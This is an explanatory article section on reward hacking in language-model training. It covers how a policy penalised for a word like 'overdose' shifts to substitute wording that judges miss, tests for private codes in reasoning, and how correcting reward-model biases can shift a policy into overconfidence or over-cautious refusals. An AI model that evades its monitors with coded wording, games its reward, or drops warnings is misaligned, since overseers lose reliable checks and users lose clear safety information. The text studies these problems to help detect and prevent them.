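Detecting words that have changed sense requires comparing the contexts they appear in. An earlier system called CantReader looked for words that appeared in different contexts in criminal marketplaces than in ordinary text such as Wikipedia. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, none of its top 20 candidate terms for drugs was correct, though they couldn't reproduce the results its creators had reported. They also objected that it was unclear which ordinary text to use for comparison. A language model's developer can avoid this problem by using an earlier checkpoint's answers to the same prompts as the baseline. OpenAI's researchers found "watchers" by reading o3's reasoning, but such a comparison might also have flagged it.

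The newest approach is to ask a language model whether a text contains coded language. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained coded language. When the prompt included only a few examples, GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% of the posts correctly, DeepSeek V4 79.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.2%. Adding descriptions of 11 ways of encoding meaning raised all three to between 82.8% and 84.3%. The share of coded posts that GPT-5.4 flagged depended heavily on the kind of substitute.

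| Kind of substitute in the post | Flagged without the descriptions | Flagged with them |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji or symbol | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Altered spelling | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Metaphor or association | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Roundabout phrase | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| Sound-alike | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Existing word with a new meaning | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| New word or compound | 51.8% | 82.1% |

The new prompt may be less effective than the improvements suggest, because the researchers sorted the posts using the same 11 categories that the prompt described. As in Fillies and colleagues' experiment, altered spellings were easier to detect than existing words with new meanings.

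Accuracy can be much lower in other languages. On 800 Chinese restaurant and shop reviews, about half of which used coded language, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3% without the descriptions and 70.0% with them. Results also vary by model. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), another test on Chinese reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best recall, a small Qwen model the best precision, and DeepSeek V3.2 the best balance of the two.

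Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, tested whether models could recognise invented slang. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 that used the same words innocently, and replaced the ambiguous words with the names of Pokémon. When GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a tweet, they were almost always right (average precision 98.1%), but they missed about four in ten of the opioid tweets (average recall 58.7%), though newer models may do better.

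Misses like these could mislead a developer who tracks both words and meaning. Suppose the policy still gives the warning in 38% of answers, 2% with "overdose" and 36% in other words. Using a judge that recognises every plain warning but only 58.7% of the substitutes, the developer would measure a rate of about 23%, and the policy would seem to have dropped almost half its warnings. Before relying on a judge, the developer should test it on answers with known substitutes and have people read a sample of the answers it marks as having no warning.

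An ordinary synonym should be much easier to interpret than a Pokémon name because it isn't coded. But a judge looking for hidden meanings would be right to pass over a sentence like "Together they can add up to a toxic dose", because it is plain English. Moderation tools are most useful for the strange substitutes that training is least likely to produce. To catch the more likely ones, the developer needs a judge that looks for a specific meaning.

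### Paraphrase tests

A paraphrase test checks whether odd wording helps the model in a way that plain wording wouldn't. To test particular words, the developer replaces only those words with plain ones in a passage of the model's reasoning, then has the model continue from the edited text. Unchanged performance is evidence against a private code, and Anthropic found no change in its paraphrase test on mathematics problems.

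A fall in performance is harder to interpret. The paraphraser may have misunderstood the passage, or the model may do worse after any text it didn't write itself. A fair test therefore needs a comparison. Suppose the model solves 80% of problems with its original reasoning, 66% when plain words replace the suspect ones, and 78% when synonyms replace the same number of unrelated words. Only 12 of the 14 lost points then seem to depend on the suspect words. It could also help to rewrite twice, as Reber and colleagues did, and compare the plain version with one that the paraphraser has changed back.

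Answers to users should be tested on readers. One group could read the paracetamol answer with the substitute and another could read it with "overdose". Both groups would then say whether it is safe to take the tablets. If the first group makes more mistakes, the substitute has made the warning less clear, even if a judging model rates the two versions as equivalent.

These tests can reveal a private code or a euphemism that is too vague, but they can't rule out that a term spread because of a penalty. "Toxic dose" would pass easily, because replacing it with "overdose" changes nothing, even if a penalty was the only reason it spread.

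### Dialect, technical terms and other false alarms

Many of the words these methods flag will have nothing to do with evasion. Monroe and colleagues warn that groups of speakers also differ in dialect and style. A policy trained on more conversations with Scottish users may start to say "wee", and one trained on clinical questions may prefer "hepatotoxicity" to "liver damage". A doctor would consider "hepatotoxicity" the more exact term, but in a frequency list the change looks very like a euphemism.

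Politeness can also be mistaken for evasion. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Turkish and English euphemisms, gives "passed away" for "died" as a common courtesy, and notes that "dismissed" can be a gentle word for "fired" or simply mean "rejected". A chatbot that says "passed away" to a grieving user may be doing what its developer wants.

Word lists are especially bad at handling ambiguous words. Carpenter and colleagues collected every tweet containing "fenty" from a 1% sample of Twitter in September 2022. The word can mean fentanyl, but it is also a make-up brand, and only 6.7% of the tweets were about opioids. Language models did far better by using context, with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.13 for the best word list.

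Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Firoozfar and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5.4, given the longer prompt, flagged about 77% of the coded posts and about 10% of the others. That is respectable when nearly half the posts are coded. But if only 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers contained evasive wording, the same detector would flag about 77 of them and about 990 of the others, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. The researchers advise using their method for initial screening, not automatic enforcement.

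A control run without the penalty removes many of these false alarms, because dialect, courtesy and clinical vocabulary should spread just as much in that run. Outsiders studying a released model can't do this. Zhu and colleagues faced the same limit with Reddit. They could show that people wrote "pot" for marijuana, but not that anyone did so to get past a moderator, since "pot" may just be the normal word on a forum about drugs.

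### Why a detector can't both train and check a model

If a developer adds a working detector to the reward to penalise the substitutes as well, the policy will learn from whatever the detector misses. Suppose the judge that looks for overdose warnings becomes part of the penalty, and its reported rate falls from 38% to 3%. The policy may have dropped the topic, or it may have found a wording that readers understand but the judge misses. The developer can no longer use that judge to tell which happened, because training has selected for answers that get past it.

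A developer needs at least one check for substituted vocabulary that never affects the reward. Using another model as the second judge offers limited help because judges can share weaknesses, as they did in Wong and colleagues' programming experiments. The check should work differently from the penalty. If a judging model supplies the penalty, the check might be a person reading the answers, a test of what readers understood, or a record of what the trained model did.

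Held-out detectors can also become less reliable as developers use their scores to make choices. A developer who trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on the held-out detector may be selecting for wording that the detector misses, though far more weakly than training against it would. The same can happen when a team adjusts its penalty after every disappointing score. Developers can avoid this problem by reserving a set of prompts and human readers for a single test after all such choices have been made. The readers should judge new answers from the finished model, because its wording may have changed since the earlier checks.

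## Whether correcting a reward model removes the problem or moves it

Suppose a developer finds that a policy writes "toxic dose" because its reward model penalises "overdose", so they correct the reward model and train the policy again. That may solve the problem, or the policy may start to avoid another word, sound more confident than it should or drop warnings. Lamparth and colleagues call the second outcome reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias from a reward shifts the policy onto another, correlated one.

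### What a correction can do to a policy

Lamparth and colleagues study corrections that target one feature. They approximate a reward model's scores on the audit distribution by a weighted sum of features such as length, stated confidence and flattery, and use each feature's weight as the measure of how much the model relies on it. A correction brings the target feature's weight closer to zero. The simplest correction subtracts the feature times its weight from every score, which makes that weight exactly zero and leaves the others unchanged.

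The outcome depends on what policies do with the two rewards. The researchers compare the optimal policy under the original reward with the optimal policy under the corrected one, and look at two things: whether the answers really improved, and whether any other irrelevant feature changed. (A feature is irrelevant if it makes no difference to true quality once the other features are fixed.)

| True quality of the answers | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
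|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side shift |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution, neutral |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution, harmful |

In the paracetamol case, success would mean that the policy uses "overdose" again where the word is useful and otherwise behaves as before. If its answers also became more confident than the facts justify, that would be a side shift. Overcorrection could happen if the penalty on the word had been suppressing some reckless answers, which would now return.

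The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the weight. For example, human raters and model judges may link length to flattery differently, so a length correction fitted to one group's comparisons could work even if one fitted to the other's fails.

### How a bias can pass its test and still affect the policy

The measured reliance is an average over the audit answers, but the policy trains on its own answers. Suppose a corrected reward model deducts 1 point for "overdose" in medical answers and adds 1 point for it in news summaries. The measured reliance would be zero on an audit set with equal numbers of each, but a policy trained only on medical questions would still lose a point for using the word.

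Lamparth and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The first correction, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, fits a smooth curve to score against length and subtracts it from the score. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value.

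That figure pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In one reward model, the correlation went from +0.088 to −0.228, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. On a set of school maths problems, the same correction left all five reward models favouring longer answers. With one of them, the share of selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

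The second correction, from Fein and colleagues, did better. It removes a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones. On AlpacaEval, it brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero in all five reward models. The answers selected after correction beat the uncorrected model's selections slightly more than half the time for four of the models, and 46.2% of the time for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers. The retests didn't measure confidence or flattery in the selected answers, so where quality fell, the cause could be overcorrection or substitution.

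### Why no audit can settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed audit distribution can always distinguish between success, success with a side shift, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit answer.

Their proof uses three abstract features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward is the sum of all three, although only quality matters. In the audit answers the features are uncorrelated. The correction removes length from the sum. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the reference policy's answers, the formula for the optimal policy implies that its average changes by

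change = −ρ/β

where ρ is the feature's correlation with length in those answers. With β = 0.5, four reference policies produce four different outcomes:

| ρ for confidence | ρ for quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | +1 | Success with a side shift |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.2 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | Overcorrection |

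The rows differ only in the reference policy. The audit answers, the reward and the correction are the same, so every possible audit score is the same. A correction that works for one company's chatbot could therefore fail for another's, even if both use the same reward model.

Confidence falls in the substitution row, although the name "substitution" suggests a rise. The definition counts a shift in either direction. If confidence instead had a correlation of −0.5 with length, it would rise by 1 and the proof would still hold. Anyone who reports a substitution should therefore give its direction.

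The theorem shows that audit scores can mislead, but not how often they do. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, other researchers trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of error. A reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N selection worked, and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning did. An audit therefore helps in choosing a reward model, but it is far from conclusive.

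An exception is when the audit set consists of the reference policy's own answers and the developer knows β. The developer can then estimate what the optimal policy would do by weighting each answer by exp(reward/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy often gives answers that the reference policy rarely writes, such as those with a coined word.

A second theorem shows that a developer can determine the outcome from the policies alone, by measuring how true quality and every irrelevant feature changed between the two policies' answers. This is almost true by definition, since those changes define the outcomes. The changes are hard to measure, because the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors and a complete list of features to watch. If the list is incomplete, finding no change shows only that nothing on the list shifted. Averages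 can also hide a change, for instance if half of a policy's answers become more confident and the rest become less confident.

Tests that only check how a reward model ranks answers also miss changes in the scale of its scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. In the earlier example, where only the plain word is penalised, halving the scores would raise "overdose" from 4% to 24% of answers. A developer might credit a correction with this recovery when it only shrank the scores. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction, and testing the correction with at least two reference policies from different model families.

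### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To test whether substitution occurs in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against a current reward model from the Skywork family. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of an answer and ran each setting four times for 600 steps. They then gave the trained models free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

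| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But with the heavier penalty, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly and became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty produced none of these changes, so the penalty must have caused them. MMLU accuracy didn't fall, which suggests that the model hadn't become less capable overall.

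The researchers attribute this to the extra words needed to express doubt. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so the heavier penalty lowers the score by roughly 0.7 points. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already mark down that phrase. The length penalty adds to the pressure to sound certain.

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence that the pressure moved to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of the growth came from lower accuracy. The accuracy estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52), but its interval still lies below that of the unpenalised runs (0.53 to 0.58). Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly test whether the reward relied more on confidence in the trained policy's answers, or whether the policy refused more questions. The penalty may have lowered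 accuracy in some other way, with the extra confidence as a side effect.

The feature that shifts also seems to vary. The test for flattery was whether policies abandoned an answer when a user pushed back, and they didn't become significantly more likely to do so. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, policies under a similar length penalty drifted towards over-cautious refusals. The only evidence for this drift is a set of examples, but a developer watching for overconfidence would probably have missed it.

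### What 30 published works measured

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and found that none had enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting (for two of these, the evidence comes from the retests above). Twelve others reported better results from the optimised policies but didn't report enough about other features to rule out a shift. The remaining 13 didn't measure how the policy's true quality changed. None of the 30 measured how confident the policies sounded.

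The review mainly shows how rarely researchers check whether a correction moves the problem. These gaps don't show that the corrections failed. Several of the twelve works with better results may have removed the problem without moving it, and a correction that causes a small shift elsewhere may still be good enough for users.

### From length to topic words

The training experiment concerned length, so applying its result to topic words is an inference. The theorems cover any feature a program can measure, including how often an answer contains "overdose". But the experiment added a penalty to restrain a feature that reward models often over-reward, whereas correcting a topic-sensitive reward model means removing a penalty that should not exist. This difference could matter a lot.

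In the earlier example, the reward model penalises both "overdose" and "toxic dose", so the policy uses the roundabout phrase 86% of the time. Now suppose the developer removes only the penalty on "overdose".

| Wording | Both words penalised | After correcting "overdose" | After correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "overdose" | 11% | 87% | 70% |
| "toxic dose" | 3% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Roundabout phrase | 86% | 12% | 10% |

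The correction is incomplete because the penalty on "toxic dose" remains and the policy now uses "overdose" more than the reference policy did. Few readers would mind, since the warning is in plain language again. A second correction restores the original mix of terms and leaves nothing to correct. Adding penalties has no such end point. Instagram users, for example, invented new tags after each restriction.

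A policy that avoids a natural word such as "overdose" only because of a penalty will go back to it once the penalty is gone, without having to discover anything new. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that correcting the reward model can have a lasting effect. However, the argument assumes that the penalty on the word was entirely a mistake. If reckless answers use the word more than careful ones do, part of the penalty was discouraging recklessness, and removing it could bring those answers back. The developer then has to train the reward model to recognise recklessness itself.

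### Training data that separates the fault from the word

One way to correct a reward model is to add comparisons in which the real fault varies. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that does this. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

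A second set of comparisons trains the reward model to ignore irrelevant features. The researchers pair a question with two answers that don't address it and label the result a tie. Both answers are equally useless, so any difference in their scores must come from features that shouldn't count, such as length or polish. They therefore don't have to list these features, which is an advantage over correcting them one at a time.

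For the paracetamol case, the language model could rewrite a careful answer to be reckless while keeping the word "overdose". The tied pairs could include one answer with the word and one without it, both attached to a question about gardening. A developer would have to test whether a reward model that learned to ignore the word there would also ignore it in a medical answer.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in the safety category by up to 13.2%. It also improved results in best-of-N selection, including on maths problems and a safety test. The selection results are some evidence about optimisation, because selecting from more answers exposes rarer errors in the reward model. But Srivastava and colleagues base their downstream claims on selection from a fixed policy, so these results are weak evidence of how a policy would change over thousands of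 updates.

### Splitting the reward model's internal representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, and only the first can affect the score. A second scoring component is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. It must still be possible to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, so the model can't simply discard information. Length and stock phrases should end up in the part that doesn't affect the score.

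The researchers compared CausalRM with three other reward models on maths problems. They measured how often each reward model preferred the better answer, then how often a policy trained against it solved the problems. Before this training, the policy solved 66.9%.

| Reward model | Correct preferences | Problems the trained policy solved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
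| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM is the clearest example here of why audits aren't enough. It was less than 2 percentage points worse than the standard reward model on fixed comparisons, but the policy trained against it was almost 20 points worse. That policy's reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

To test whether reward models learn to favour an irrelevant phrase, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of most of the preferred answers in the dialogue training data and a few of the rejected ones. On test answers that sometimes began the same way, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. CausalRM's scores also hardly varied with length. A similar experiment could test whether CausalRM resists a false association with a topic word, by adding "overdose" to most of the rejected answers.

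However, these tests of length and phrasing examined the reward models. The main results for the trained policies are accuracy and win rates, which show that the answers improved but not that other features stayed the same. The method also keeps whatever helps predict preferences, and in biased data that may include the word "overdose". The part of the representation labelled "causal" may therefore also contain features that don't cause quality, and Lamparth and colleagues note that preference data alone can't determine which features do.

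### Switching off internal features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same text, one with formatting such as bold type and bullet points and one without. They found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

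Six reward models were tested on a benchmark with a Hard split, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, and an Easy split, where the right one does. Correcting the models raised accuracy by 7.3 points on Hard and lowered it by 5.1 on Easy. The fall is expected, since the models had been getting some Easy answers right by favouring good formatting. When both answers had the same style, accuracy changed by about 1 point.

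A reward model that ignored style should score about equally well on Easy and Hard. The edit only reduced the gap from 42 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, which the benchmark also varies. Removing one feature left a correlated one in place, which a policy trained against the edited model could still exploit.

Cruder edits failed badly. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain answers, one reward model's score rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy. The edited model favoured plain answers and was no better at judging quality. An audit can catch this overcorrection if it tests for bias in both directions. The main SteerRM experiments didn't train a policy, so they don't show how the remaining gap would affect optimisation.

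Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) extend the editing approach in *BIASREDUCER*. They change only the reward model's last step, which turns its internal activity into a score. For each of seven attributes, including length, confidence, hedging and flattery, they learn a direction in the internal activity and how strongly to reduce its influence. They limit this strength so that the reward model stays nearly as accurate on ordinary comparisons. For a new set of answers, the method ranks the attributes by how much they affect the scores and combines several edits.

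One test used 1,000 real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least as heavily formatted. A reward model built on Mistral-7B matched people's preferences in 20.3% of these comparisons before the edits and 56.1% afterwards. The researchers then trained two policies against this reward model, with and without the edits, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the answers.

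| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Flattery | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is the best experimental evidence that correcting a reward model can remove the problem rather than move it. The researchers trained policies from two different model families and measured several features of their answers, none of which got more than trivially worse. The second policy is the same Llama model that became less accurate under the length penalty. Editing several biases at once, including the preference for confidence, may have left fewer biases for the policy to exploit.

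But the comparison doesn't include factual accuracy or stated confidence, the two measures that revealed the harm in the length experiment. A judge's quality rating might not fall much if a fluent answer contained more errors. Liu and colleagues also found that different datasets needed different edits. A policy's answers change throughout training, so edits chosen at the start may no longer be right by the end.

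### Judging meaning, removing the source and training less

A different remedy is to train the reward model to judge whether an answer encourages a dangerous dose. It should then score "overdose" and "toxic dose" the same, so switching between them would not raise the reward. Similarly, some detectors in the programming experiments kept working because they tracked the shortcut instead of the comments about it.

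A judge that scores meaning can still miss some cases, as Wong and colleagues' judges did. If its instructions penalise any discussion of overdoses, it also pushes the policy to drop the overdose warning.

Developers can sometimes remove the source of the bias. OpenAI did this when it withdrew the reward that favoured goblins, although the habit carried over into a model already in training. For a topic penalty, the source might be a word list, a careless instruction to a judge or a set of comparisons in which the penalised word appears only in bad answers. A word list is easy to delete, but preferences that a reward model inherited from its pretrained base are harder to remove because they aren't in the comparisons.

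Limiting optimisation is the simplest remedy, but also the least selective. A larger β, fewer training steps or fewer candidates in best-of-N selection all reduce the effect of a bias, along with the effect of everything useful in the reward. In the length experiment, the lighter penalty did less damage than the heavier one, and most of its effects were too small to separate from chance with four runs. This suggests that developers can avoid some of the harm by optimising less. However, the bias stays in the reward model and will have its full effect if another team later uses that model to train harder.

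### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Since audits go wrong when the policy's answers differ from the audit answers, a developer could keep replacing the audit answers. In each round, people or model judges compare the policy's latest answers, the reward model trains on these comparisons, and the policy trains against the updated reward model. When the policy starts training, the reward model has just trained on the kind of answers it will score. As the policy changes, its answers again start to differ from the ones the reward model trained on, so shorter rounds are safer but need more ratings.

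Lamparth and colleagues consider repeated correction unavoidable for qualities that code can't check, because nobody can specify the right reward in one attempt. They warn that one round may shift a bias onto another feature, which the next round then has to correct. They argue this from theory, and their experiment covers only a single correction. A partial parallel is Baldo and colleagues' counselling run, which added penalties for one form of lecturing after another, yet the replies still improved overall.

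Repetition helps only if the new comparisons contain better information than the old ones. Raters who slightly dislike the word "overdose" will teach the same bias in every round. Rating the policy's latest answers also works poorly for penalised words, because a policy that has learned to avoid a word rarely uses it. With the earlier penalty of 2 on "overdose" alone and β = 0.2, the optimal policy would use the word in only about one answer in 10,000, so raters would have little chance to correct the penalty.

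A developer can avoid this by mixing in answers from the reference policy, or by rewriting some of the new answers to use the plain word. Raters would then compare "overdose" with "toxic dose" in answers that are otherwise the same. If the raters have no preference but the reward model scores one higher, the developer has found the error and has the data to correct it.
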